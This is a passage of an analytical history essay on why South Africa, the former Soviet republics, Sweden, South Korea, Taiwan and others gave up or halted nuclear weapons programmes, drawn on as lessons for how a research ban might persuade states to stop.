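In the 1990s four governments gave up nuclear weapons, which ought to have been much harder than the biologists' pause of a few months in their experiments. South Africa scrapped six bombs it had built in secret, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan sent the Soviet warheads on their territory to Russia. Specialists call this nuclear reversal, a term that also covers ending a programme before it has produced a weapon. Anyone who wants a government to stop dangerous research has to persuade it that stopping will leave it better off. Although none of the four was obeying a research ban, their cases show what governments wanted in return for giving up weapons and when they believed they would get it.

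### Why South Africa built the bomb

South Africa had plenty of uranium, and in the 1960s its scientists secretly worked out their own way of enriching it. They also studied nuclear explosives for use in mining and construction. In 1974 the prime minister, John Vorster, approved the development of a nuclear explosive and a test site in the Kalahari Desert. The nuclear official who later supervised the program's dismantling said the project was officially peaceful until about 1977 (Stumpf 1995). The political scientist Reid Pauly, in *I at Least Want to Be Guilty*, thinks Vorster already wanted a deterrent in 1974.

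By then the white minority government had begun to feel surrounded. A 1974 coup in Portugal ended Portuguese rule in Angola and Mozambique, which had shielded South Africa from the north. South African troops entered Angola's civil war in October 1975 with covert American support, but Congress soon cut it off. Cuba sent troops with Soviet weapons to fight on the other side, and their number eventually reached 50,000. Magnus Malan, a former defence minister, later explained the fear of a Soviet bomb: "the Russians had one and we had the Russians in Angola". Van Wyk and Möser (2019), in *1989 in South(ern) Africa*, quote him and trace the programme's growth to the war.

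South Africa had no ally, largely because of apartheid, its system of racial segregation and white rule. From 1975 the United States withheld fuel for a South African research reactor and kept South Africa's payment for it. In 1977 the IAEA gave South Africa's seat on its board to Egypt, and the United Nations imposed an arms embargo. Vorster had approved the programme in 1974, so these measures cannot have started it, but they may have strengthened the government's commitment to it.

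In August 1977 the Soviet Union told Washington that its satellites had spotted the Kalahari test site. American diplomats threatened serious consequences, and France threatened to withhold fuel for South Africa's Koeberg power station. South African ministers denied everything until the Americans offered to show them photographs. Vorster then called off a planned trial of a device containing no bomb-grade uranium, and his government promised that it did not intend to develop nuclear explosives. President Carter had written on a memo that the South Africans could lie about their plans to save face, as long as they did not carry out a test.

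Carter got what he asked for, but outside pressure stopped only the most visible step, and South Africa kept working on weapons in secret. In July 1979 P. W. Botha, who had succeeded Vorster, approved seven bombs. Armscor, the state arms company, built them in a factory that the CIA seems never to have known about. It finished the first bomb that an aircraft could drop in December 1982, and had six by 1989.

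The bombs were simple and cheap. Stumpf put the total cost at less than 680 million rand (about $200 million), although the African National Congress (ANC), the main movement against apartheid, suspected that more money had come from hidden budgets. Only about 400 people worked on the programme at any time.

South Africa planned to use these weapons to get Western help, not to win a war. At first it would neither confirm nor deny having them. If Soviet-backed forces threatened its territory, it would privately tell Western governments about them, and if those governments still did not help, it would announce the bomb or test one. "Once we set this thing off, the Yanks will come running," Botha said. Stumpf dates this strategy to April 1978. But *White Elephants* (Babbage, 2004), citing interviews by the political scientist Peter Liberman, reports that André Buys, an engineer at the bomb factory,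 began to work out a proper strategy only in 1983, because he found that nobody else had.

### Why pressure failed for so long

From 1975 the United States and others pressed South Africa to sign the NPT and admit inspectors to all its nuclear plants, but it refused for more than a decade. Pauly argues that South African leaders took the threats of punishment seriously but did not believe that giving in would end the punishment, a problem he calls the assurance dilemma. A threat works only if the target expects to be spared when it complies, and a government that penalises it for several offences makes that harder to believe. Pauly's account differs from a common explanation, which is that the threats were half-hearted because Western governments valued Pretoria as an opponent of communism.

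Pauly's best evidence is a cable from the South African embassy in Washington, sent at the end of August 1977. The embassy judged that American policy towards white-ruled southern Africa had gained so much momentum that Carter could hardly stop it even if he changed his mind. Buys remembered the choice after the Kalahari crisis in the same way: "If I have to take the punishment, I at least want to be guilty."

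By September 1985 sanctions were hurting and foreign banks were calling in their loans. A cabinet committee reviewed the programme, dropped plans to make plutonium and confirmed the limit of seven bombs, but approved money for a new weapons laboratory. The following year the US Congress passed the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act over President Reagan's veto. The Act included demands about both apartheid and nuclear weapons. An American ambassador told the foreign minister, Pik Botha, that relief from the broader sanctions would depend on political reform at home. Iraq would be in a similar position a few years later, when American officials said that sanctions would continue even if it disarmed.

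South Africa also refused to sign the treaty for security reasons, which Pauly's argument does not rule out. In May 1981 Pik Botha told Reagan that signing would end speculation about a South African bomb, and that this speculation was a useful deterrent. His ministry wrote in a secret memorandum, quoted in Pabian's *South Africa's Nuclear Weapon Program* (1995), that South Africa could not sign while it was under threat, because that would reassure its attackers. Reagan had just signalled in private that he would not insist on majority rule, so Pretoria could hope for some relief without ending apartheid, but it still would not sign. A believable promise of relief would therefore probably not have been enough while Cuban troops were in Angola. This isn't a clean test, though, because Reagan also relaxed the nuclear demands and Congress soon took the decision away from him.

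Stumpf makes the stronger claim that isolation pushed South Africa to build the bomb. He thinks the turning point came when the United States stopped supplying fuel it had contracted to provide, and so lost what little influence it had. But Stumpf worked for the nuclear establishment, which had an obvious interest in blaming foreigners. The 1977 cable is better evidence because the people who wrote it were advising their own government and had no reputation to repair.

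### What changed in 1988 and 1989

The war in Angola reached a stalemate in 1987. On 22 December 1988, South Africa, Cuba and Angola signed a settlement that would send Cuban troops home and give independence to Namibia, which South Africa controlled. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted to get out of the region's wars and was cutting support for armed movements there.

P. W. Botha suffered a stroke in January 1989, and F. W. de Klerk became president that September. Within weeks de Klerk told a small group of ministers and officials that he intended to create a full democracy, release the ANC leader Nelson Mandela, scrap the bombs and join the NPT. In November he approved a plan to do so. The enrichment plant closed in February 1990, and technicians took the bombs apart between July 1990 and the middle of 1991. South Africa joined the treaty on 10 July 1991. De Klerk did not tell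 parliament about the arsenal until March 1993.

De Klerk later cited the fall of the Berlin Wall and the collapse of Soviet communism among his reasons. Neither event can have started the process, because the Wall fell two months after he gave his first instructions and the Soviet Union lasted until 1991, but both must have made it easier to continue. The Angolan settlement fits the timing better because it came before those instructions.

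### Which explanation fits best?

The reduced threat explains why South Africa could disarm safely, but not why it scrapped all its bombs. De Klerk could have closed the factory and left the existing weapons in their vaults. Babbage reports Liberman's objection that keeping a few bombs would not have endangered the country and that scrapping them saved little money.

South Africa's wish to end its international isolation is a more direct motive. Between 1975 and 1991 its economy grew by about 1.6 per cent a year, while its population grew by 3 per cent. In a secret paper from September 1988, which van Wyk and Möser found in the archives, the foreign ministry argued that nuclear ambiguity had not deterred the ANC and had brought more pressure on the country. De Klerk told officials that he wanted as much international credit as possible for joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But when they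 met in 1990, President Bush gave him five conditions for lifting the main American sanctions, and all five concerned apartheid. Only nuclear trade depended on the treaty. De Klerk still had good reason to think that a secret arsenal would damage South Africa's efforts to end its isolation if anyone discovered it.

The coming end of white rule explains more of the details of South Africa's disarmament. Pauly treats it as the main cause, and Babbage argues that de Klerk joined the NPT to constrain a future ANC government. Van Wyk and Möser cite a foreign ministry memorandum from November 1989 recording that the country's nuclear corporation wanted South Africa to join the treaty quickly because the ANC might take power. The intelligence chief, Niel Barnard, later said he had worried about the weapons because Mandela was close to the Libyan leader, Muammar Gaddafi.

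De Klerk denied this motive when he announced the disarmament, according to the Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa Says It Once Built Atomic Bombs*. Stumpf also never got the impression that de Klerk expected the ANC to misuse the bombs, but thought that handing them over would have complicated an already difficult transfer of power. A president negotiating with Mandela could hardly have admitted distrusting him. The prospect of a handover also explains why the government destroyed the weapons and their blueprints and then bound its successors by treaty, which the other explanations do not.

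The weapons establishment also lost influence. Under P. W. Botha, soldiers and intelligence officials had sidelined the foreign ministry, but it regained influence through Foreign Minister Pik Botha's part in the Angolan settlement. By 1989 Armscor was more interested in satellites and conventional missiles than in nuclear weapons, and the nuclear corporation had come to support joining the NPT. De Klerk recalled that nobody argued hard against him. This removed an obstacle to disarmament, but Liberman (2001), in *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb*, found that politicians took the decisive steps in both building the weapons and scrapping them.

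Liberman interviewed dozens of South African nuclear policymakers to compare three explanations: security, rivalry between organisations, and international pressure. He found some support for each but did not think the case could show which was right, because the theories made weak, overlapping predictions. Purkitt and Burgess (2002), in *South Africa's Nuclear Decisions*, criticised him for leaving out the leaders' psychology. The criticism is reasonable, since Botha kept the programme for eleven years and de Klerk moved against it within weeks. But de Klerk also took office nine months after the Angolan settlement and was already planning to give up white rule, so the effects of his temperament and his circumstances cannot be separated. Most likely, South Africa disarmed because peace in Angola had made it safe to do so, and it acted quickly because a change of government was expected.

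### A secret disarmament

South African officials were as afraid to admit that they had built nuclear weapons as they had been to comply. In November 1989 de Klerk accepted a plan for the nuclear corporation to admit making weapons-grade uranium but not weapons. In 1991 officials watched inspectors in Iraq destroy equipment and confront the Iraqi government, and they feared the same treatment if they disclosed everything. The inspectors who arrived in South Africa that November did not press them about weapons. "They never asked us, so we never had to lie," Stumpf recalled.

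The inspectors concentrated on the nuclear material, checking twenty years of records to see whether the uranium that had gone into the enrichment plant matched what had come out. Most of the uncertainty came from the depleted uranium left over from enrichment. More than 270 cylinders of it contained, in total, far more of the explosive isotope than the bomb material did, and nobody had measured them precisely. The IAEA accepted South Africa's account in 1993 but did not conclude until 2010 that all its nuclear material was in peaceful use, even though the country was cooperating and the inspectors were looking for something they could weigh.

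### Who controlled the weapons in Ukraine?

South Africa chose to build its nuclear weapons, while Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan inherited theirs when the Soviet Union broke up at the end of 1991. The more than 4,500 nuclear weapons then in Ukraine made up the third-largest arsenal in the world.

Ukraine's parliament had already promised in July 1990 that the country would have no nuclear weapons. The Chornobyl reactor disaster of 1986 had turned many Ukrainians against anything nuclear. Lawfare's *Ukraine's Nuclear Moment* explains that supporters of independence also opposed the weapons because they thought a country could not be truly sovereign while it hosted weapons that Moscow commanded.

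Russia had removed the smaller battlefield weapons from Ukraine by May 1992, leaving about 1,900 long-range warheads, 176 intercontinental missiles and 44 bombers. In her book *Inheriting the Bomb* (2022), Harvard researcher Mariana Budjeryn used archives and interviews to reconstruct what happened to them. She and three other specialists revisited the disputed points in *The Disintegration of the USSR and the Fate of the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025).

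Only the Russian president could order a launch, using a briefcase that needed a key and a six-digit code to activate the launch system. The Ukrainian president, Leonid Kravchuk, asked engineers for a button that would block a Russian launch from Ukrainian soil, but they could not make one. He settled for a spoken code that he shared with the general commanding the missile forces in Ukraine. The general was not to carry out an order from Moscow without it, so Kravchuk had a veto as long as the general stayed loyal.

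Ukraine did have the warheads themselves, although Budjeryn wrote in her book that Moscow kept control of the three central storage sites. Steven Pifer, an American diplomat who took part in the negotiations, remembered Ukrainian and later Russian officers telling him otherwise. Budjeryn has since accepted the correction, because a memoir by a former missile commander in Ukraine states that the sites came under the Ukrainian armed forces in 1992. She thinks this strengthens her argument that Ukraine had more say than people usually allow, but she does not think it changed the balance of advantages and disadvantages.

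### Could Ukraine have kept them?

Ukraine had some of what it needed for its own nuclear deterrent. Sinovets notes that Ukrainian factories had produced 70 per cent of the Soviet Union's land-based strategic missiles. James Woolsey, who soon became head of the CIA, wrote in 1992 that Ukraine's military industry could support a nuclear-armed state, according to The National Interest's *Deceit, Dread, and Disbelief*.

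The warheads were a bigger problem than the missiles. Russian plants had designed and serviced them, and Ukraine could mine and mill uranium but not enrich it or separate plutonium. According to an account published by the National Security Archive, the guaranteed storage life of some warheads began to run out in 1993, and some had started to heat up. In a paper on its nuclear options, also published by the National Security Archive, Ukraine's foreign ministry estimated that the country had about a third of the components of a nuclear missile complex. It cited American estimates of $1 billion for a storage site and $400–500 million a year to reprocess material from the warheads. The economy was already shrinking fast, and the ministry warned that such spending could undermine economic reform.

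South Africa had made six bombs for less than Ukraine would have spent on reprocessing in a single year. The costs are not fully comparable, because South Africa's crude weapons needed only enriched uranium and a simple mechanism, while Ukraine had inherited a superpower's stock of complicated ones. Ukraine might have tried to reuse the uranium in a few of them. Sinovets points out that Kravchuk sought American money for a plant to dismantle warheads in Ukraine, and that the plant might also have let Ukraine rebuild some.

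Budjeryn called keeping the weapons a real but high-risk option for Ukraine and thought the country chose what was best for it at the time, according to VCDNP's *Inheriting the Bomb* (2023), an account of a talk she gave in Vienna. A review by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation claims she showed that keeping them was never an option, but her own conclusion fits the evidence better. Ukraine had the warheads, the missile factories and the expertise, but it lacked money and could not count on several years without interference.

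Russia might well have interfered if Ukraine had tried to keep its nuclear weapons. When Ukrainian President Leonid Kravchuk suspended the transfer of battlefield weapons to Russia in early 1992, Russian officials warned that those still in Ukraine might be destroyed there. The United States would also have objected, and Ukraine needed Western loans.

### What Ukraine asked for and what it got

In February 1993 the Ukrainian foreign ministry recommended giving up the weapons, and most of the defence ministry and the president's staff agreed. Parliament was more reluctant. Its members feared that the diplomats would settle for too little, and some wanted to keep the newest missiles with conventional warheads. Pifer wondered whether the two sides were playing good cop and bad cop, but a former Ukrainian official avoided answering when he asked years later.

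Ukraine wanted payment for the uranium in the warheads, help with the cost of destroying missiles and silos, and protection after disarmament. It also claimed to own the weapons, at least temporarily, and the NPT had no category for such a state. Budjeryn thinks the treaty mattered a great deal because it gave Ukraine a clear route to acceptance and made any other course look illegitimate. Her finding is useful evidence that the NPT can influence a state's choice. The selection effect is weaker here than usual, because Ukraine had not sought the weapons and had not joined the treaty when it acquired them. However, a government that never tried to build nuclear weapons is easier to persuade to give them up.

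In January 1994 Ukraine, Russia and the United States agreed that Russia would supply reactor fuel equivalent to the uranium in the warheads, and that the United States would pay to eliminate the missiles, silos and bombers. Ukraine also received relief from its oil and gas debts, according to the National Security Archive's *The Budapest Memorandum 1994 After 30 Years* (2024). The last warheads had left for Russia by June 1996.

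Belarus and Kazakhstan resisted less than Ukraine and joined the NPT before it did. Möser highlights Budjeryn's explanation that each government's attitude depended largely on its relations with Russia. Ukraine, which was already quarrelling with Moscow over Crimea and the Black Sea Fleet, bargained hardest.

In the Budapest Memorandum of 5 December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, not to use or threaten force against it, and not to put economic pressure on it to gain advantages. They also promised not to use nuclear weapons against it, except in response to an attack by Ukraine in alliance with a nuclear state. They agreed to ask the Security Council to act if an aggressor used or threatened to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, and to consult if questions arose about these commitments.

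The Budapest Memorandum did not oblige anyone to defend Ukraine. Diplomats called its promises "assurances" to distinguish them from the security guarantees that NATO members give one another. It set no penalty for breaking them, and Russia could veto any action in the United Nations Security Council. Most of the promises repeated commitments Russia had already made in the United Nations Charter and other agreements. The United States and Britain also signed the memorandum, but it gave Ukraine no new means of enforcing those commitments.

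### Was disarmament a mistake?

Russia seized Crimea in 2014, started fighting in eastern Ukraine and launched a full invasion in February 2022. Many people in Ukraine and elsewhere have concluded that the country should have kept nuclear weapons.

The argument has force. Russia broke every important promise in the memorandum, and its nuclear weapons have protected it from the consequences. The United States announced at the start of the invasion that it would not send troops. Budjeryn contrasts this with the Gulf War and the wars in Yugoslavia, where Western governments intervened because they ran no nuclear risk. She told Euromaidan Press that fear of a Russian nuclear strike also delayed weapons deliveries, and that Ukrainians died as a result. If Russian warheads could deter NATO, a few Ukrainian ones might have made Russia hesitate to invade.

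Pifer and Budjeryn reply that this compares the real Ukraine with one that could never have existed. As Budjeryn puts it, a Ukraine that had kept part of its arsenal "would not be the same country it is today but with nuclear weapons". It would have lost much of the Western aid, credit and political support that helped it through the 1990s. It would also have had to survive the years before the weapons worked, when Russia would have had the strongest reason to attack and Ukraine would have had no way to deter it.

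Some defenders of the decision add that nobody foresaw the invasion. Budjeryn found that few people in Kyiv in the early 1990s feared a major Russian war, and Pifer observes that the most outspoken advocate of keeping the weapons seemed more concerned with deterring the United States. This excuses the people who made the decision but doesn't show that they were right. Russia was already visibly pressuring Ukraine over Crimea in 1992, and Ukraine asked for guarantees because it was uneasy.

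On balance, the wars show that Ukraine received too little for its weapons, but they do not show that it could have turned those weapons into a deterrent. A better bargain might also have been possible. Budjeryn argues that in 2014 Ukraine made too little use even of the assurances it had. South Africa had refused to disarm partly because it doubted that its opponents would ever stop punishing it. Ukraine relied on promises about how other governments would behave twenty years later, which no government can guarantee. Any state that gives up a capability it cannot quickly rebuild takes the same risk.

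### Have other governments drawn the lesson?

Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, complained about the memorandum just before the invasion. In October 2024 he said that Ukraine needed either nuclear weapons or NATO membership, then explained that it was not trying to build a bomb. Möser sees growing support for nuclear weapons in Ukrainian opinion polls.

Leaders elsewhere have talked about nuclear weapons more than they have acted to get them. In January 2023 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, said that his country might build its own bomb if the threat from North Korea grew. That April he reaffirmed South Korea's commitment to the NPT in exchange for a larger role in American nuclear planning. In March 2025 the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament that Poland should explore options involving nuclear weapons, and said he was talking to France about extending French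 nuclear protection. In 2022 Belarus dropped its constitutional pledge to stay free of nuclear weapons. The following year it announced that Russian weapons had arrived, but Russia kept control of them.

By the end of 2025, no member had left the NPT or announced a weapons programme since Russia's invasion of Ukraine. This is only moderately reassuring, because South Africa kept its arsenal secret for more than a decade. Governments may also have concluded from the invasion that nuclear weapons would make them safer, but not yet acted on that conclusion. North Korea had already drawn a similar lesson from Iraq and Libya, and needed no more persuading to keep its bombs.

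The countries that felt most exposed to Russia mainly looked for allies. Finland joined NATO in 2023 and Sweden in 2024, after both had long stayed out of military alliances. Neither began a nuclear programme, although Sweden had run one in the 1950s and 1960s. They seem to have concluded from Ukraine's experience that they needed a real security guarantee, and they were able to get one through NATO. By the time of Tusk's speech, European governments had begun to doubt the American guarantee as well.

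## Why did other states stop before they had a bomb?

South Africa and the former Soviet republics had weapons to bargain with. About twenty other countries explored or began a weapons programme and stopped before they had a bomb, and one of them, Sweden, restricted the research itself. Their reasons for stopping give some idea of what incentives or threats a research ban would need to keep its members from leaving.

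Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, set out three competing explanations. The first is security. A state seeks the bomb when it faces a serious military threat that it cannot meet any other way, and stops when the threat fades or an ally offers protection. The second is domestic politics. A programme grows when scientists who want funding, officers who want a larger role and politicians who want votes control the decision, and declines when they lose that control. The third is norms, meaning shared ideas about how a respectable state behaves. A government may want the bomb as a sign of modernity, or refuse it because refusing has become the sign of a good international citizen.

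Sagan thought most scholars accepted the security explanation too easily. They started from a government's decision and worked backwards to the threat that must have caused it, or to the change that must have removed the threat. Leaders' own accounts don't help much, because leaders like to say they acted in the national interest.

Sagan's main counterexample to the security explanation was India. China tested a bomb in 1964, two years after fighting a war with India, yet India neither rushed to build its own nor consistently sought a guarantee from a nuclear power. It didn't explode a device until 1974. Indira Gandhi, the prime minister, made the decision with a few advisers and nuclear scientists, and her defence minister learned of it about ten days before the test. Her government was then unpopular and in the middle of breaking a railway strike. Public support for her rose by a third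 in the following month. Sagan conceded that this didn't prove she had acted for domestic reasons, but he thought the evidence for domestic motives was better than any offered for the security explanation.

*The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (Monteiro and Debs, 2014) defended the security explanation by adding a second condition. A state must want the bomb, which requires a grave threat and no ally reliable enough to deal with it. It must also survive the years of building the bomb, when its enemies have strong reason to attack before it finishes, and for that it needs either considerable strength of its own or a powerful protector. A weak state therefore cannot get the bomb without a protector, but it will not want the bomb if that protector is fully reliable. According to Monteiro and Debs, the only weak states that succeed are those whose allies protect them but leave some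 of their important security goals uncovered.

The theory neatly explains why so few states have the bomb, but Sagan's complaint applies to it too. Once a state has stopped, a scholar can easily conclude that its ally must have been reliable. Cases are more useful when documents show what the government believed at the time.

### Sweden's ban on bomb research

Sweden belonged to no alliance and faced the Soviet Union across the Baltic. Within weeks of Hiroshima, its military leaders asked FOA, the new national defence research institute, to report on the atomic bomb. The historian Thomas Jonter studied FOA's declassified papers for the Swedish nuclear inspectorate. His report, *Sweden and the Bomb* (2001), describes a plan for a state-controlled company, AB Atomenergi, to build reactors that ran on Swedish uranium and could make both electricity and plutonium. By 1955 FOA had concluded that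 it could produce a weapon if it had the plutonium. The eventual aim was about 100 small bombs, mainly for use against an invasion.

The prime minister, Tage Erlander, at first favoured the bomb, but his Social Democratic Party was divided. In 1958 FOA drew up two programmes for parliament to choose between, one to design a weapon and the other to study how to protect the country against nuclear attack. In July parliament approved the protection programme and put off a decision on the weapon programme. Swedish scientists could now do "protection research" but could not work directly on designing a bomb.

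The two programmes were fairly similar. FOA had estimated that the weapons programme would need 395 people and 120 million kronor, and the protection programme 283 people and 100 million. Both involved producing plutonium, although the protection programme did not need it to be weapons-grade. The overlap was hard to avoid, since anyone who wants to know what an enemy's bomb would do must understand how it works.

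In 1960 the government tried to set a more precise limit by telling FOA not to do research aimed at producing technical and economic information for making or testing nuclear weapons. That spring and summer, AB Atomenergi delivered reports, ordered by FOA, on how to make weapons-grade plutonium, including the cost and staffing of a factory. Jonter concludes that FOA went beyond the permitted limits at least a couple of times. Olof Forssberg, a defence ministry lawyer who led an official inquiry in the 1980s, found that it never did. They disagree partly over whose research it was. The restriction applied to FOA but not to the commander of the armed forces, so FOA could say that it was merely answering his questions.

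Ministers must have known roughly what was going on. Jonter thinks they used the term "protection research" to escape criticism while keeping the weapons option open. The 1958 decision still stood, but from 1962 the government's annual directives no longer contained the ban, so nobody spelled out what it prohibited. The reasons for the omission remain unclear.

The research ban did little to hold back Sweden's knowledge of weapons. FOA learned to produce plutonium metal a gram at a time, and handled about 0.7 kilograms of plutonium in all. In 1962 a study group could outline a weapon with the force of 5,000 to 50,000 tons of TNT, and it priced an arsenal of 100 at between 1.1 and 2 billion kronor. In 1965 planners thought Sweden could go from a decision to production in five and a half years, down from seven years in a 1963 estimate. Jonter (2010), in *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear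 Weapons, 1945-1968*, judges that by the end Sweden could have produced weapons within a few years. The main obstacles were industrial, since Sweden still lacked a plant to separate plutonium and enough heavy water that was free of foreign inspection.

Jonter (2019), in *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb*, gives several reasons why Sweden gave up the option of building nuclear weapons. Public support for a Swedish bomb fell from 40 per cent in 1957 to 17 per cent in 1965, and opposition rose from 36 to 69 per cent, after years of campaigning by churches, unions, writers and the Social Democratic women's federation. The army and navy feared that nuclear weapons would take money from them, and even the air force worried about funding for its new fighter.

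American policy also made the bomb more expensive. From the late 1950s the United States sold enriched uranium cheaply to countries that promised not to use it for weapons. This gave Swedish power companies little reason to pay for reactors that ran on natural uranium, and without those reactors the military would have to build its own. Sweden also depended on American missile technology. In 1963 Glenn Seaborg, head of the American Atomic Energy Commission, denied to a Swedish scientist that the low uranium price had a political purpose, then asked whether Sweden was planning to make nuclear weapons.

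A 1960 American policy paper said the United States should be prepared to help Sweden if the Soviet Union attacked only Sweden. Jonter found no evidence that anyone told the Swedish government, but Swedish officers seem to have sensed a change and believed that the American nuclear umbrella now covered their country. This belief made it easier for supporters of a Swedish bomb to give way. In 1966 the government refused to fund further preparations for building weapons, and in 1968 Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

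Farago (2025) argues, against Sagan, that security shapes both domestic politics and norms. The Swedish case partly supports this, since voters and officers can more easily reject a weapon if they expect someone else to protect them. But Erlander's doubts went back to 1957, before the American policy of 1960, and the campaigners did not rely on an American promise that nobody had made public. Domestic politics probably mattered most, and the research ban helped by giving the government a reason to wait. While it waited, opponents organised and the civilian programme moved away from the reactors that a bomb would have needed.

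### How Washington stopped South Korea

South Korea had a treaty with the United States and 63,000 American troops on its soil, but in 1970 the Nixon administration decided to withdraw about 20,000 of them. Se Young Jang, cited in *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976* (Burr, 2017), considers this a major reason for President Park Chung-hee's interest in the bomb. North Korean commandos had attacked Park's residence in 1968, and he thought the American response to North Korean provocations had been weak. Nixon added to Park's doubts in 1971 by approaching China without consulting Seoul.

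In *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*, Hayes and Moon (2011) analyse a declassified CIA report on South Korea's nuclear weapons programme. In December 1974 President Park authorised work on weapon design, under the code name Project 890. About fifty people worked on the warhead, but they quarrelled and made little progress, while the missile team grew to more than 250. To get plutonium, South Korea tried to buy a French plant for separating it from spent fuel, a Belgian fuel laboratory and a Canadian research reactor. The reactor was the same type that India had used to make the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear explosion.

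These purchases exposed the programme. In July 1974 the American embassy reported only a "visceral feeling" that South Korean military planners wanted the bomb. A French diplomat then confirmed to an American official that France was negotiating to sell the plant. The National Security Archive's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Ambitions* (2017) also credits a CIA officer, Richard Lawless, with discovering the secret programme in early 1975. South Korean officials insisted that the plant was for research, and their ambassador in Washington argued that it was too small for weapons. The deputy secretary of state replied that a year's continuous operation could yield 20 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about three Nagasaki-type bombs, and the ambassador admitted that this point was "devastating".

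A memorandum published by the National Security Archive proposed telling South Korea that the US administration would withdraw its request to Congress for $249 million in credits for a power reactor if Seoul bought the French plant. American officials eventually warned that the weapons programme threatened the alliance. Canada had used its reactor sale to press South Korea into ratifying the NPT in April 1975, while work on the warhead was under way. France agreed not to object to a cancellation if its supplier was compensated. Park gave up the French plant in January 1976 and suspended the weapons programme, Project 890, that December.

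Park wanted a bomb because he feared that the United States would abandon South Korea. The American threat to do so still worked, because the bomb was years away. American intelligence at first thought South Korea could have one by 1980, then changed its estimate to within ten years. If Park had lost the alliance in 1976, he would have faced North Korea with neither American support nor a bomb. This fits Monteiro and Debs's theory, which depends on the danger a state faces before it finishes building a bomb.

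Washington also reassured Park. In August 1976 North Korean soldiers killed two American officers in the border zone, and the United States responded with warships and daily flights of B-52 bombers. Hayes and Moon think that such shows of commitment were the main reason he backed down, although the CIA also pointed to the project's poor results. The threats and the reassurance came within months of each other, so it is hard to say which mattered more. Later events suggest that commitment was important. In January 1977 President Carter ordered American nuclear weapons and an infantry division out of South Korea, and that September the missile work resumed, but in June 1978 the CIA found no sign of work on weapon design or of efforts to obtain bomb material. Carter suspended the troop withdrawal the following year.

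In 2004 the South Korean government disclosed that its scientists had done forbidden experiments without telling the IAEA. They had separated a little plutonium in 1982 and enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000.

South Koreans now want the bomb more than their government does. In early 2023, The Diplomat's *South Korea's First Attempt at Going Nuclear* reported a survey in which nearly 77 per cent of them thought the country needed its own nuclear weapons. Geopolitical Monitor's *The Secret History of South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program* later put support at 60 to 70 per cent, and attributed it partly to North Korea's arsenal and partly to fear that Donald Trump would withdraw American troops. President Lee Jae-myung, who took office in June 2025, has said that South Korea will keep its commitments under the NPT. In November 2025, however, the United States agreed to support South Korean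 efforts to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel for civilian use. South Korea entered 2026 without a weapons programme, but it hoped to acquire technology like that of the plant Washington had made Park give up.

### Taiwan was caught twice

Taiwan began its programme after China's 1964 nuclear test, and a CIA estimate quoted in Thinking Taiwan's *Taiwan’s Nuclear History* directly links the two. Canada supplied Taiwan with a research reactor of the type that India used. In 1974 the CIA concluded that Taiwan was running its nuclear programme "with a weapon option clearly in mind" and could make a device in about five years (Taipei Times, 1999).

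IAEA inspectors caught Taiwan the first time it tried to make bomb material, and in September 1976 the premier, Chiang Ching-kuo, promised that Taiwan would not reprocess spent fuel, according to The Diplomat's *Declassified US Attempts to Rein in Chiang Ching-kuo's Nuclear Ambitions* (2016). The next year inspectors found that Taiwan had tried to use spent fuel outside the reactor site, in violation of safeguards. The United States, which sold Taiwan its power reactors, their fuel and most of its arms, said that further nuclear cooperation depended on a change of course. It demanded that Taiwan dismantle its plutonium facilities and return American-supplied plutonium, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed*. By April 1977 Taiwan had closed a laboratory for handling highly radioactive material and abandoned plans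 for another heavy-water reactor, Taipei Times (2007) reports. Even so, American officials had to confront Taipei in secret three years in a row.

In 1979 the United States recognised the government in Beijing and gave notice that it would end its defence treaty with Taiwan. It kept selling arms to Taiwan but no longer promised to fight for it. In the 1980s Taiwan began building a secret plant to separate plutonium, and scientists at its nuclear institute wrote computer codes to simulate nuclear explosions. According to ABC 17 News, Chang Hsien-yi, who led the work on the codes, was working for the CIA. He informed for six years, according to Barnes & Noble's description of a book based partly on interviews with him. He later told Focus Taiwan that he feared ambitious politicians would use the weapons. He fled to the United States around the start of 1988, and Washington soon made Taiwan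 shut down the institute's research reactor.

In Taiwan, as in Iraq and the Soviet biological weapons programme, an insider revealed what inspectors were unlikely to find. Taiwan was also easier to watch than most countries. According to a note by the National Security Archive, West German diplomats and members of Taiwan's elite passed on information too.

Taiwan is a difficult case for Monteiro and Debs's theory. In the 1980s it faced a grave threat from China, and the United States still sold it arms but no longer promised to defend it. This is close to their description of a weak state that gets the bomb. Their theory explains why Taiwan wanted a weapon after the United States pulled back, but Taiwan failed because the United States had a spy in the laboratory doing the weapons work and controlled things Taiwan needed.

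### How Argentina and Brazil reassured each other

Argentina and Brazil had no powerful enemies, and neither had an ally that could easily order it to stop. Military governments in both countries had refused to join the NPT, which they thought unfair to states without nuclear weapons. Sagan reports that supporters of the security explanation attribute the two countries' restraint to their peaceful relations, as they had not fought each other since 1828. But that explanation leaves unclear why they had worked towards a nuclear capability at all.

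According to the case notes for Monteiro and Debs's article, there is little evidence that Argentina ever feared Brazil. The notes describe Argentina's nuclear programme as a search for technological independence, and agree with earlier research that it was not aimed at building weapons. Argentina started a secret enrichment plant after American laws of 1977 and 1978 cut off supplies of enriched uranium to countries outside the NPT. The plant was designed to enrich uranium to about 20 per cent, well below what a bomb usually needs. Brazil's armed forces ran a secret programme of their own, and its air force drilled a deep shaft that looked suitable for a nuclear test. Yet Admiral Maximiano da Fonseca, navy minister from 1979 to 1984, thought a Brazilian bomb would be stupid. "We have no threats," he said (quoted in Debs and Monteiro, *Nuclear Politics*, 2016).

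Argentina and Brazil began to improve relations while both were under military rule. They settled a dispute over dams on shared rivers in 1979 and signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980. Brazil supported Argentina during the Falklands War of 1982. Defeat in that war helped to end military rule in Argentina, where Raúl Alfonsín took office as president in December 1983. In 1985, José Sarney became Brazil's first civilian president in two decades.

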